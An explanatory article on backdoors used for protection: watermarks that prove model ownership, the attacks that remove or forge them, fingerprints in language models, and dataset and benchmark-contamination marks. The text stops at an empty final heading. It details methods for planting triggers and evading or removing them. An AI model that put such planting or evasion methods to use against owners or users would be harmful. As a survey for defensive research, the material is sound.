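# Beneficial Uses of Backdoors in Neural Networks: Watermarks, Trapdoors and Verification

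## What is a backdoor, and how can it prove who owns a model?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A backdoor is an extra behaviour that someone deliberately trains into those weights. It links a secret input pattern, called the trigger, to an output chosen by that person, and it stays inactive on ordinary inputs. Researchers first studied backdoors as an attack, and most of the literature still treats them that way. Since 2018, some researchers have also planted backdoors in their own models and datasets for protection, at first to prove that someone had copied a model.

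In the standard example of the attack, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) trained a detector on photographs of US traffic signs. They added copies of the stop-sign photographs to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on each sign, and labelled those copies "speed limit". The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer testing this detector on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong, because none of them contains the sticker.

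### The definition, and who can see what

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, gave the definition that most work on ownership builds on. Let $f$ be the ground truth, meaning the label a person would give to each input. A backdoor is a pair $(T, T_L)$: a trigger set $T$, which is a secret list of inputs, and a function $T_L$ that assigns each of them a wrong label. A model $\hat{M}$ contains the backdoor if

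$$\Pr_{x \notin T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq f(x)\right] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \in T}\left[\hat{M}(x) \neq T_L(x)\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

A backdoored model labels inputs outside the trigger set correctly and gives the chosen wrong labels to inputs in the set, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ in each case. The first condition covers only inputs that have a true label. Some triggers are patterns that can be added to any input, like the yellow square, but a finite list of trigger inputs is enough for an ownership test. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (2025) still sets the same two requirements, normal accuracy and the expected responses to the triggers.

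What a person can do with a backdoor depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, as the customer of an online service does. With white-box access, they can also read the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce an output. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) also assume that a white-box attacker knows the training data.

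Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually to adapt it to a particular task. Someone who takes a model may fine-tune it for ordinary reasons or to try to remove its watermark. Gu and colleagues found an early hint that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. They retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign detector on Swedish signs, and its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs carrying the trigger. In a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

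The definition of a backdoor doesn't depend on the planter's motive, and the planter can use their secret knowledge of the model in several ways. A backdoor can be evidence of a model's origin, because a stranger's model that reproduces the secret replies very likely descends from the planter's model or data. It can also be bait, a deliberate weak spot that leads an attacker's search for adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong) to results the defender recognises. It can be a switch that turns a behaviour on or unlocks a capability. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, built triggers into language models that switch on refusals, privileged answers or an identifying reply. Finally, a backdoor can provide a known answer for testing a tool. For example, someone who planted a dependence on a yellow square knows that a method for explaining the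 network's decisions should find it.

### The scheme of Adi and colleagues

Adi and colleagues considered a company that sells a trained model and fears that a customer will resell it. The company can query the reseller's service but cannot inspect the weights. It needs a secret that only its own model would reproduce, and proof that it had the secret beforehand. Otherwise anyone could query a model on a hundred unusual images, write down the outputs and present the list as a watermark.

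A cryptographic commitment solves this second problem. It works like a sealed envelope. The owner publishes a string computed from a secret value and some random bits, for example with a cryptographic hash function. The string does not reveal the value (the commitment is *hiding*), and the owner cannot later open it to a different value (it is *binding*). The scheme has three algorithms.

1. *KeyGen* draws a trigger set of $n$ inputs with their wrong labels and computes $2n$ commitments, one for each input and one for each label. The trigger set and the random bits form the secret marking key. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes with a time stamp, for instance on a blockchain, before any dispute arises.
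2. *Mark* trains the backdoor into the model. The owner can train from scratch on the ordinary data and the trigger set together, or take a finished model and continue training with the trigger set added.
3. *Verify* takes both keys and a suspect model. It checks that the committed labels really are wrong, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the suspect gives the committed label on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the triggers.

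Verification must include a check that the labels are wrong. Otherwise, a claimant could commit to ordinary cat photographs labelled "cat", and every competent classifier would appear to be stolen.

Adi and colleagues require such a scheme to have four security properties. It must be *functionality-preserving*, meaning that the marked model is as accurate as an unmarked one. *Non-trivial ownership* means that an attacker who knows the algorithm cannot prepare a key in advance that will pass verification on models he has never seen. *Unremovability* means that an attacker who has the marked model and knows the method and the public commitments cannot efficiently produce an equally accurate model that fails *Verify*. *Unforgeability* means that someone who has the public commitments but not the secret key cannot convince a third party that the model is his.

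The argument is fairly direct for three of the four properties. The model stays accurate by the definition of a backdoor, since the trigger set is a vanishing share of all possible inputs. To forge a claim, an attacker would have to open somebody else's commitments. For non-trivial ownership, suppose an attacker commits in advance to a set of images and labels. If they are real photographs with wrong labels, an accurate model will rarely make those mistakes. If the images are meaningless, he has to guess what an unknown model will output on them, and he cannot change the guess afterwards.

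### What the theorem assumes

The proof of unremovability assumes that a commitment scheme and a "strong" backdoor exist. A strong backdoor is defined as one that is hard to remove without knowing the trigger set, meaning that removing it should take about as much work as training an accurate model from scratch. Under these assumptions, the proof shows that publishing the commitments does not help an attacker. It leaves open whether any real network contains a backdoor this strong. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objects that the claim of persistence is unproven, and presents a removal attack that needs no knowledge of the triggers.

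Later theory suggests that the assumption cannot hold for every task. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) proved that a defender can remove all backdoors from a model without detecting any of them if the task's true labels lie close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one with a few dominant frequency components. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proved that every classification task admits at least one of a backdoor-based watermark, a defense against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every model trainable within given resources. However, the paper constructs a watermark only for a special class of tasks, and only against attackers with limited computing time. Its definition also requires trigger inputs that nobody can tell from ordinary data, which Adi and colleagues did not require. So for the image classifiers that people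 watermark in practice, unremovability has to be tested by experiment.

The scheme has a second limit, which its designers state openly: it is only *privately verifiable*. To run *Verify*, the owner has to hand over the trigger set. A judge can keep it confidential. A dishonest verifier can retrain the model on those same images with other labels, or pass the list to the thief, and the key is then spent. The owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal one per dispute, and because the images and labels are random, revealing some of them gives away nothing about the others. But a model can hold only so many before its accuracy suffers. It would be convenient if the triggers followed some hidden rule that stayed secret even after examples of it leaked. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this is impossible when the rule enters training only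 through labels. Anyone with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the planter used can rerun the planter's procedure and recover the rule. (The result concerns reconstructing the rule, and not removing the backdoor.)

Adi and colleagues sketch a way to verify ownership publicly without using up the key. The owner commits to a larger trigger set and opens about half of it, chosen at random, for inspection. If all the opened labels are wrong, most of the unopened ones almost certainly are too. For the unopened half, the owner then uses a cryptographic protocol called a zero-knowledge argument to convince a verifier that the commitments open properly and the model outputs the committed labels, without revealing anything else. Adi and colleagues left a practically efficient version as an open problem.

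### Accuracy of marked models

In their experiments, Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract images as triggers and gave each a random class label, such as "automobile". They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and added two triggers to every training batch. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, each batch also held 100 ordinary images, so each trigger appeared about ten times per pass through the data. Adding four or eight triggers per batch worked less well.

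| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Trigger-set accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unmarked | 93.42 | 7.0 |
| | marked from scratch | 93.81 | 100.0 |
| | marked after training | 93.65 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | unmarked | 74.01 | 1.0 |
| | marked from scratch | 73.67 | 100.0 |
| | marked after training | 73.62 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | unmarked | 66.64 | 0.0 |
| | marked from scratch | 66.51 | 100.0 |

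The watermark changes test accuracy by less than half a point, raising it on CIFAR-10 and lowering it on the other two datasets, while accuracy on the trigger set goes from chance level to perfect. The ImageNet result matters most because that dataset has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, so a model trained on it is the closest of the three to one worth stealing.

The finding has held up. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to classifiers that compare very long vectors, and tested ordinary neural networks for comparison. With 50 triggers making up about 1% of the training data, the ordinary networks lost at most 0.34 percentage points of accuracy on four datasets and matched at least 49.7 of the 50 trigger labels on average.

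### The ownership test in numbers

How many matches does it take to accuse someone? Suppose the suspect model has no connection with the owner's. The owner drew each of $K$ labels uniformly at random from $C$ classes, so whatever the suspect outputs on a given trigger, the drawn label agrees with it with probability $1/C$. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that an innocent model reaches $m$ or more is

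$$\sum_{j=m}^{K} \binom{K}{j} \left(\frac{1}{C}\right)^{j} \left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{K-j} .$$

With 10 classes and 100 triggers, an unrelated model matches about 10 labels by chance, so the unmarked CIFAR-10 network's 7 matches are unremarkable. The chance of 90 or more matches is about $6 \times 10^{-78}$, and the chance of 30 or more is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$. An owner who tested a million unrelated models against the 30-match threshold would expect about 0.02 false alarms. A thief could therefore destroy most of the mark and still leave strong evidence, but the original *Verify* would reject the model because it requires 90 matches when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

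Each match is stronger evidence when there are more classes. With 100 classes, an innocent model matches about one label in a hundred, so ten matches are as strong evidence as thirty are with 10 classes (the probability of this happening by chance is about $8 \times 10^{-8}$). For 50 triggers and a false positive rate below one in a thousand, Poursiami and colleagues calculate that an owner needs 18 matches with 6 classes, 14 with 10 and 8 with 26. They checked the formula by running 36,000 trials per dataset with keys unrelated to the models under test. At the 14-match threshold, the formula predicts false alarms in 0.029% of trials (about 10), and they observed 0.014% (about 5) on one ten-class dataset and 0.042% (about 15) on the other.

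The exact sum is the right choice here because the simpler formula that Adi and colleagues give for the size of the trigger set contains an error. They require $|T| > n \ln 2 / (1/|L| + \varepsilon - 1)$, where $|L|$ is the number of classes and $2^{-n}$ is the acceptable chance of a false claim. With 10 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the denominator is $-0.8$, so a trigger set of any size would satisfy the condition. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite for the formula, gives $|T| \ge n \ln 2 / \left(2(1 - \varepsilon - 1/|L|)^2\right)$. With the same values, 70 triggers are enough for a chance of $2^{-128}$. They used 100 images, which was more than enough, and the error does not affect their experiments.

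All these probabilities rest on two assumptions. One is that the labels are random and independent of each other. Adi and colleagues assumed that an innocent model outputs random labels on meaningless images, which is doubtful because a network may well sort most abstract pictures into one or two classes. Poursiami and colleagues assumed instead that the owner draws the labels at random, so the calculation holds even if the model favors a few classes. But a claimant who picked the labels by hand, knowing which classes networks tend to give such pictures, could get more matches than chance predicts on many innocent models. Generating triggers and labels from a committed secret key, as Poursiami and colleagues do, makes this much harder.

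The other assumption is that the claimant fixed the triggers before seeing the suspect model, which the time-stamped commitments are meant to show. The threshold for passing the test must also be fixed in advance, because a claimant who sets it afterwards can pick one that the suspect model meets. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), on marks for networks that process graphs, recommends committing to the threshold and the calibration procedure along with the triggers and the key, and having an independent auditor run the test. Even then, it treats a pass as technical evidence for a claim, not as cryptographic proof of authorship or a rule for deciding the legal question.

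## Can an ownership mark be removed, or claimed by someone else?

An ownership test can fail even when its statistics are sound. Someone who has taken a model can remove the mark, or stop the owner from testing for it by refusing queries that look like triggers. They can also claim ownership themselves, so that a judge faces two apparent owners.

### The first fine-tuning tests

Adi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could remove an ownership mark. They considered it the most likely attack because people often fine-tune models, and it takes less data and computing than training does. They assumed a strong attacker with as many training examples and passes through the data as the owner had used. They tried four versions of fine-tuning. One updated the existing weights in only the last layer, and another updated them in every layer. The other two first replaced the last layer with random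 weights, then retrained either that layer alone or the whole network.

Marks trained into a model from the start survived all four versions of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with about the same trigger accuracy as before. Marks added to a finished model did worse. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy fell sharply when the last layer was replaced and the whole network retrained. Both kinds of mark had scored 100% before fine-tuning, so that score is a poor guide to how durable a mark is.

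Adapting the model to a new task weakened the mark more. After retraining on STL-10, another collection of photographs, the marked CIFAR-10 model still matched 72% of the trigger labels and the CIFAR-100 model 62%. An ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 matched 24%, which is still overwhelming evidence because an unrelated model would match about one label in a thousand. But a model adapted to new classes no longer outputs the old labels, so the owner needs white-box access to attach the original output layer to the suspect network before testing it.

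The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. All this fine-tuning used the rate from the end of the original training, when it was lowest. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* reports that in 2019 Chen and colleagues removed such marks by fine-tuning, and argued that the marks had survived earlier fine-tuning only because the rate was so low.

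### Removal attacks on image classifiers

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* presented two stronger attacks. Neither needs the triggers or any correctly labelled data. In the black-box attack, the thief sends ordinary unlabelled images to the marked model and trains a new network on the labels it returns. In the white-box attack, the thief starts from the stolen weights, trains them with a penalty that discourages memorising odd examples, and then repairs the accuracy by fine-tuning on images labelled by the marked model. The experiments covered marks that used a logo added to images, a fixed noise pattern, and the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues.

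| Dataset and mark | Accuracy lost, black-box (points) | Trigger labels still given, black-box | Owner's training time | Black-box attack time | White-box attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logo | 3.7 | 8.1% | 166 min | 244 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 2.4 | 3.4% | 178 min | 208 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10, abstract pictures | 3.0 | 20% | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |
| CIFAR-100, abstract pictures | 1.2 | 1% | 203 min | 177 min | 10 min |

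With 10 classes, a model would match about 10% of the trigger labels by chance, so three of the four marks were gone. The fourth, which used abstract pictures on CIFAR-10, still matched 20%. If the trigger set held 100 images, an unrelated model would match 20 or more about once in 500 trials, so this result is suggestive but much weaker than the evidence the owner started with.

A strong backdoor is supposed to take about as much work to remove as training from scratch. On CIFAR-10 the black-box attack took longer than the owner's training, so it doesn't violate that definition, although it saves the thief from labelling the data. The white-box attack took between a twentieth and a third of the training time, which does violate the definition.

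Two years later, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), ran the broadest test of this kind, on eleven watermarking schemes. Some are backdoors, while others write a message into the weights or activations. Attackers who modified the stolen weights had a third of the training data, while those who trained a copy had all of the training images but took their labels from the marked model. A removal counted as successful if the model lost at most five points of accuracy and the mark fell below a threshold that an unmarked model would pass 5% of the time. For the scheme of Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, that threshold was about 15 matches in 100. An owner would need far more matches than that to accuse anyone, so the standard is a demanding one for the attacker.

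None of the eleven schemes was robust. On CIFAR-10, attackers removed every mark while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, they lost at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the eleventh, the entangled watermarks described below. The most effective attack was transfer learning. Here, the attacker takes a network that someone else trained on other images and trains it further on the marked model's outputs. This removed every mark on CIFAR-10 and most on ImageNet. Combined with one other training technique, it removed all eleven on both datasets.

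The attack was also cheap. Lukas and colleagues put the cost of training an ImageNet model from scratch at $43, for 100 hours on one rented graphics processor, and the cost of transfer learning at about $10, for 23 hours. Data was a tighter limit than money. A successful attack needed about 5,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet, all from the same domain as the owner's data. The attack failed when the thief had only images from other domains. On CIFAR-10 nearly all the marks survived, and on ImageNet the copy was too inaccurate to be useful.

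### Why a copy loses the mark

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explain the problem with a very small network. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and it should output 1 when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. The owner adds a mark: the output must also be 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, a value that never occurs in ordinary use. With $R(z) = \max(0, z)$ and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, this network does both jobs:

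$$y = \sigma\left(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\right).$$

For ordinary inputs, the expression in brackets reduces to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is the right rule. At $x_2 = -1$ it equals $x_1$, which is never negative, so the output rounds to 1, as the mark requires. A thief can query the network on ordinary inputs and train a copy on the answers. The copy that Jia and colleagues obtained this way computes $\sigma(0.96x_1 + 1.08x_2 - 1)$ on ordinary inputs, which is nearly the same rule. But at $x_2 = -1$ the value in brackets is at most $-0.04$, so the output rounds to 0. The copy lacks the mark even though the thief did nothing to remove it, because none of the queries used to train the copy involved the mark.

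The same separation appears in trained networks. Jia and colleagues marked a small network that reads handwritten digits, using a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger, and recorded which of its 32 hidden neurons were active. The triggers activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. This explains why a mark reduces accuracy so little. It also explains why attacks on the weights can work, since a thief can disturb the part of the network that holds the mark without doing much harm to the rest.

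### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues therefore tried to make the network use the same neurons for both. Their triggers are images from one class with a small pattern added and the label of another class, the target. During training, they measure how well the network's internal representations separate the triggers from ordinary images of the target class, using a quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss:

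$$\text{SNNL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\|x_i - x_j\|^2/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-\|x_i - x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the representation of one image, $y_i$ records whether it is a trigger or an ordinary image, and $T$ sets how much weight distant points receive. The fraction is large when a point's near neighbours belong to its own group. Mixing the groups makes the fraction small and the loss large, so training on the triggers favours a high loss, with a weight $\kappa$ that the owner chooses. A larger $\kappa$ makes the mark harder to lose but reduces accuracy more.

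They then trained a copy of each model on that model's outputs. The table gives the share of triggers that each copy assigned to the target class, minus the share for an unmarked model.

| Task | Ordinary mark | Entangled mark |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% |
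| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The improvement is large on the easy tasks but smaller on the harder ones, where results also vary a lot between runs (the CIFAR-10 figure has a standard deviation of 12 points). Entangling lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average and by about three at worst. Jia and colleagues calculate that even at the CIFAR-10 rate, an owner can claim the model with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. That is a low standard for an accusation, since one in twenty models that weren't stolen would be wrongly flagged.

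Entangling has not been proven to resist removal, and it depends on keeping the design secret. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker who guessed the right pair of classes cut the watermark's success rate from 48.8% to 6.3%, while a wrong guess cut it only to 22.8%. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that trying them all would cost more than the theft saves.

Jia and colleagues also found that their entangled mark survived transfer learning, whereas Lukas and colleagues found that transfer learning removes it. Jia and colleagues took a copy that already carried the mark and adapted it to a different set of traffic signs. Lukas and colleagues started from somebody else's unmarked network and trained it on the marked model's answers. They suggest that the mark is lost because it sits in low-level features, which a network trained elsewhere already has and doesn't need to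 relearn. Their experiment is the better guide to what a thief would do, because it yields a working copy of the stolen model.

### Certified watermarks

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to end the cycle of new marks and new attacks with a mathematical guarantee. Their mark is still a backdoor, but the owner tests for it by making many copies of the suspect model, adding random noise to each copy's weights, and taking the median of their accuracies on the trigger set. The owner also adds similar noise during training so that the mark tolerates it.

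Let $\theta$ be the weights of the owner's model, $\delta$ the change an attacker makes to them, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Write $h_p(\theta)$ for the $p$-th percentile of trigger accuracy among the noisy copies. Then for every change of length less than $\epsilon$,

$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \ge h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose $\epsilon = \sigma$. Since $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16, the owner looks up the 16th percentile for their own model. If that is 80%, no change shorter than $\sigma$ can bring the median for the stolen model below 80%, however clever the attack.

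The guarantee covers only an attacker who starts with the owner's weights and moves them a limited distance. Bansal and colleagues concede that this isn't fully realistic, though they found that stronger attacks do tend to move the weights further. The certified test also requires white-box access to the suspect model. The guarantee doesn't apply to a copy trained from scratch on the model's outputs, which was the most successful attack in the tests of Lukas and colleagues, because the copy's weights need not be close to the original ones. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, their mark also outlasted earlier ones under the fine-tuning and copying attacks they tried, even in a black-box test without the noise, but the certificate doesn't cover that result.

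### Filtering the owner's queries

A thief who runs the stolen model as an online service can evade the owner's test without removing the mark, by giving a random answer to any query that looks like a trigger. Jia and colleagues tried this against their entangled marks on Fashion-MNIST with two standard anomaly detectors. One caught 99.9% of the triggers and the other 92.8%, so either would probably have defeated the ownership test. But the detectors also flagged many ordinary images, which lowered the service's accuracy by 7.0 and 8.6 points.

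Filtering out trigger queries harms the thief's service more when the triggers resemble ordinary queries. Abstract pictures look nothing like what a customer would send, so filtering them out should do much less harm. Lukas and colleagues tested a cruder variant in which the service blurs, compresses or otherwise alters every incoming image. This often weakened a mark but seldom removed it. Filtering also leaves the evidence in the weights, where an owner who obtains the model through a court could still find it.

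### Fingerprints in language models

In a language model, the mark can be a fingerprint, a secret prompt that makes the model give a fixed identifying reply. A reply can be any string of text, so one match is much stronger evidence than one match from an image classifier with ten classes. Xu and colleagues proposed the best-known method, Instructional Fingerprinting, in 2024. In *Position*, Li and Kim (2026) rebuilt and retested it on Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

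The fingerprint consists of eight secret strings made of classical Chinese characters, Japanese Pokémon names or random tokens. Each sits inside a template with an instruction to decrypt a message and a note that the message is a fingerprint. The correct reply is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. Li and Kim added eight near-miss strings with a different reply, so that the model would learn to distinguish them from the secret ones, and 112 ordinary instructions to preserve its general behaviour. Training on these 128 examples took less than a minute on three graphics processors.

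The model gave the hedgehog reply to all eight secrets, and still did so after fine-tuning on two general instruction datasets and on a set of school mathematics problems. It also did so after Li and Kim deleted the least important 20% of its weights and then fine-tuned it. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. None of these tests involved an attacker who had worked out the template, or merging, which combines the weights of several models into one.

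Secrecy was the weak point. Li and Kim prompted the model with inputs that came closer and closer to the real triggers:

| Prompt | Number tried | Fingerprint appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the marker that starts a text | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The same marker and the words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Random secret, similar template | 112 | 50.9% |
| Random secret, exact template | 112 | 47.3% |
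| Similar secret, similar template | 8 | 100% |
| Similar secret, exact template | 8 | 100% |

The last two rows are based on eight prompts each, so their 100% is a rough figure. The first row is the most worrying, because it requires no knowledge of the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues had reported a rate of 0.05%. At 0.7%, someone who let the model write 500 texts from an empty prompt would have a 97% chance of seeing the fingerprint at least once. Li and Kim note that the phrase appeared three or four times in each text that contained it. The model seems to have learned little from the near-miss examples, since a random secret in the right template worked about half the time.

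These misfires happen only in a model that carries the fingerprint, so they don't lead to false accusations about other models. But a thief can learn from them that a fingerprint exists and roughly what it looks like. Li and Kim argue that the thief could then train it away, although they didn't test this. The template also makes filtering easy, since a service could refuse any prompt that mentions a fingerprint.

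### False and competing claims

A thief may find it easier to add a mark than to remove one. Adi and colleagues simulated this by training a second set of 100 triggers into a model that had carried a mark from the start of its training. The model then passed both ownership tests. When they fine-tuned it further, accuracy dropped significantly on the second set but improved on the original. A judge with access to the weights could use this difference to tell which mark came first.

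It works because the thief added a mark to a finished model. But a thief who trains a copy from scratch on answers from the owner's model can include their own triggers from the beginning. Jia and colleagues tested this case with entangled marks by switching off the copy's least active neurons and retraining it on data labelled by the owner's model. The thief's mark disappeared with less than 10% of the neurons switched off, while the owner's remained, because answers from the owner's model carry traces of the owner's mark but not the thief's. If the owner had used an ordinary mark, it would barely have transferred to the copy, and the thief's mark might be the only one left.

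A time-stamped registry helps in some cases. If both parties have to register commitments to their triggers, the thief's entry will normally carry the later date. But the date shows only who registered first. If a thief takes an unregistered model, adds a mark and registers it, the thief will hold the earlier registration, and the real owner would need a dated copy of the original to show that it lacks the thief's mark.

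Registration also doesn't show that the triggers are a fair test. Some schemes build triggers from adversarial examples, and unmarked models can often give the "secret" answers to those. To keep false alarms at 5% on ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues had to set the threshold for one such scheme, Blackmarks, at 81% matching answers. Chance is about 50% for Blackmarks because each trigger encodes a single bit. For the random labels of Adi and colleagues, the threshold was less than 1%. Someone who registered adversarial triggers with a low threshold could claim models they had never seen.

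Li and Kim raise two further problems with the registry that Xu and colleagues proposed for fingerprints. The registry could leak the secrets it holds, and each fingerprint can be used in only one dispute, because using it reveals it. The registry can avoid leaking secrets by storing only commitments, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, but that scheme has the second problem too. The owner of a language model would have to train in a new fingerprint after each use, and copies already in circulation would still carry only the old one.

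In all of these experiments, the researchers made both the original model and the copy, so they knew the right answer before they ran the test. A court hearing a real dispute would not have that knowledge. It would also have to decide how much someone can change a model before it stops being the owner's, a question that Adi and colleagues left open.

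## Can planted triggers show what a model learned, forgot or relied on?

People can plant a backdoor in a model without training it themselves, by altering the data that someone else trains it on. Dataset publishers, and people who give a company their photographs or messages, can then query a model with their trigger to test whether it learned from their data, or whether it still retains data that the company promised to delete. Researchers also use planted triggers to score methods for explaining a network's decisions.

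### Marks in a dataset

A dataset watermark is a set of altered examples that leaves a detectable behaviour in models trained on the dataset. In the design of Yiming Li and colleagues, the owner stamps a trigger on a small share of the images and changes their labels to one target class. To test a suspect model, the owner takes fresh images from other classes and submits each one twice, with and without the trigger. Let $P_w$ be the probability that the model gives the target class with the trigger, and $P_b$ the probability without it. The owner accuses the model's developer if a paired t-test rejects the null hypothesis

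$$H_0:\ \mathbb{E}[P_w] \le \mathbb{E}[P_b] + \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a margin such as 0.2.

A model trained without the dataset can still happen to respond to the trigger, perhaps because a white patch looks like part of the target class. The t-test doesn't account for this, because it only covers chance in the choice of test images. To find out how common such responses are, the owner has to test models that weren't trained on the dataset.

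Changing the labels has two drawbacks. A curator who checks the labels may notice the altered examples, and every honest user of the dataset gets a model with a planted error that anyone who discovers the trigger can exploit. Clean-label marks address the first drawback by adding the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so all the labels remain correct. *Did You Train on My Dataset?* (2023) applies such marks to text, images and audio. The second drawback remains, because the trained model still puts other inputs in the target class when they carry the trigger.

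Yiming Li and colleagues addressed the second objection in 2022 with an untargeted watermark. It scatters the model's answers to triggered images over many classes, so an attacker can't steer the model to a chosen class, but the answers are still wrong. The domain watermark of Guo and colleagues (2023) avoids these errors. It teaches the model to correctly classify some hard images that other models get wrong, and the owner uses this success as evidence.

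People can also make false ownership claims about marked datasets. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) compared owners' triggers with forged ones for eight kinds of mark, on two image datasets and two network designs. The forged trigger's success rate was at most 1.2 percentage points below the original's, and for one mark on CIFAR-10 it was higher, at 99.0% against 93.9%. A judge could not tell the owner from the forger by success rates alone. A time-stamped commitment to the trigger, made before the dataset's release, would help, as it does for model watermarks.

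### Catching models that trained on the test

A public benchmark stops measuring ability once a model has trained on its questions and answers. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open language model. The model correctly answered 16.1% of a set of ten-option questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and 47.5% after one pass of training on them. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the questions with marked versions that contained the phrase "Trust your intuition-select one!" and listed a planted option as the correct answer. After one pass of training on this set, the model chose the planted option on 97.5% of the marked questions, up from 9.2% before training.

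That looks conclusive, but a model that always picks option A when unsure has a one-in-ten chance of matching the planted option, and if it does, it will match on nearly every marked question at once. Counting questions would therefore exaggerate the evidence. Cheng and colleagues use $B$ different triggers and count each of them only once. For each trigger, they draw a target at random from $K$ possible answers. The trigger counts as activated if its target is the answer that the model gives most often when the trigger is present. As with the random labels in the ownership test for models, the number of triggers that a clean model (one that never saw the marked questions) activates then follows a binomial distribution, here with $B$ trials and probability $1/K$. With eight triggers and ten options, the chance of seven or more is

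$$8 \times 0.1^7 \times 0.9 + 0.1^8 = 7.3 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The tests covered five open models of about seven or eight billion parameters, each before and after one pass of training on the marked data. Big-Bench-Hard is another multiple-choice benchmark, but Alpaca is a set of open-ended instructions, so its planted "answers" were stock opening phrases such as "I love questions like this!"

| Data | Possible answers | Triggers activated after training (of 8) | Triggers activated before training (of 8) | Chance of a clean model reaching the lowest count after training |
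|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 | 0 to 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca | 10 | 4 to 8 | 0 | 0.5% |

The low count on Alpaca comes from Llama-2, and the other four models activated all eight triggers. (The paper prints this last probability as 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.502%.) In the runs with only one trigger, two of the five clean models matched the planted MMLU-Pro answer by chance, which shows the value of using several.

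The guarantee covers only false accusations. A developer who wants to cheat could look for repeated filler phrases and delete them. Cheng and colleagues concede that some contaminated models will escape detection, but argue that having to clean the data is a deterrent. In their main experiments, they also trained each model on the test set alone, which makes the triggers easy to learn, whereas benchmark questions that leak into a web crawl are a tiny share of the training text. The method also can't help existing benchmarks, since the marks have to be in place before release.

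### Datasets without labels

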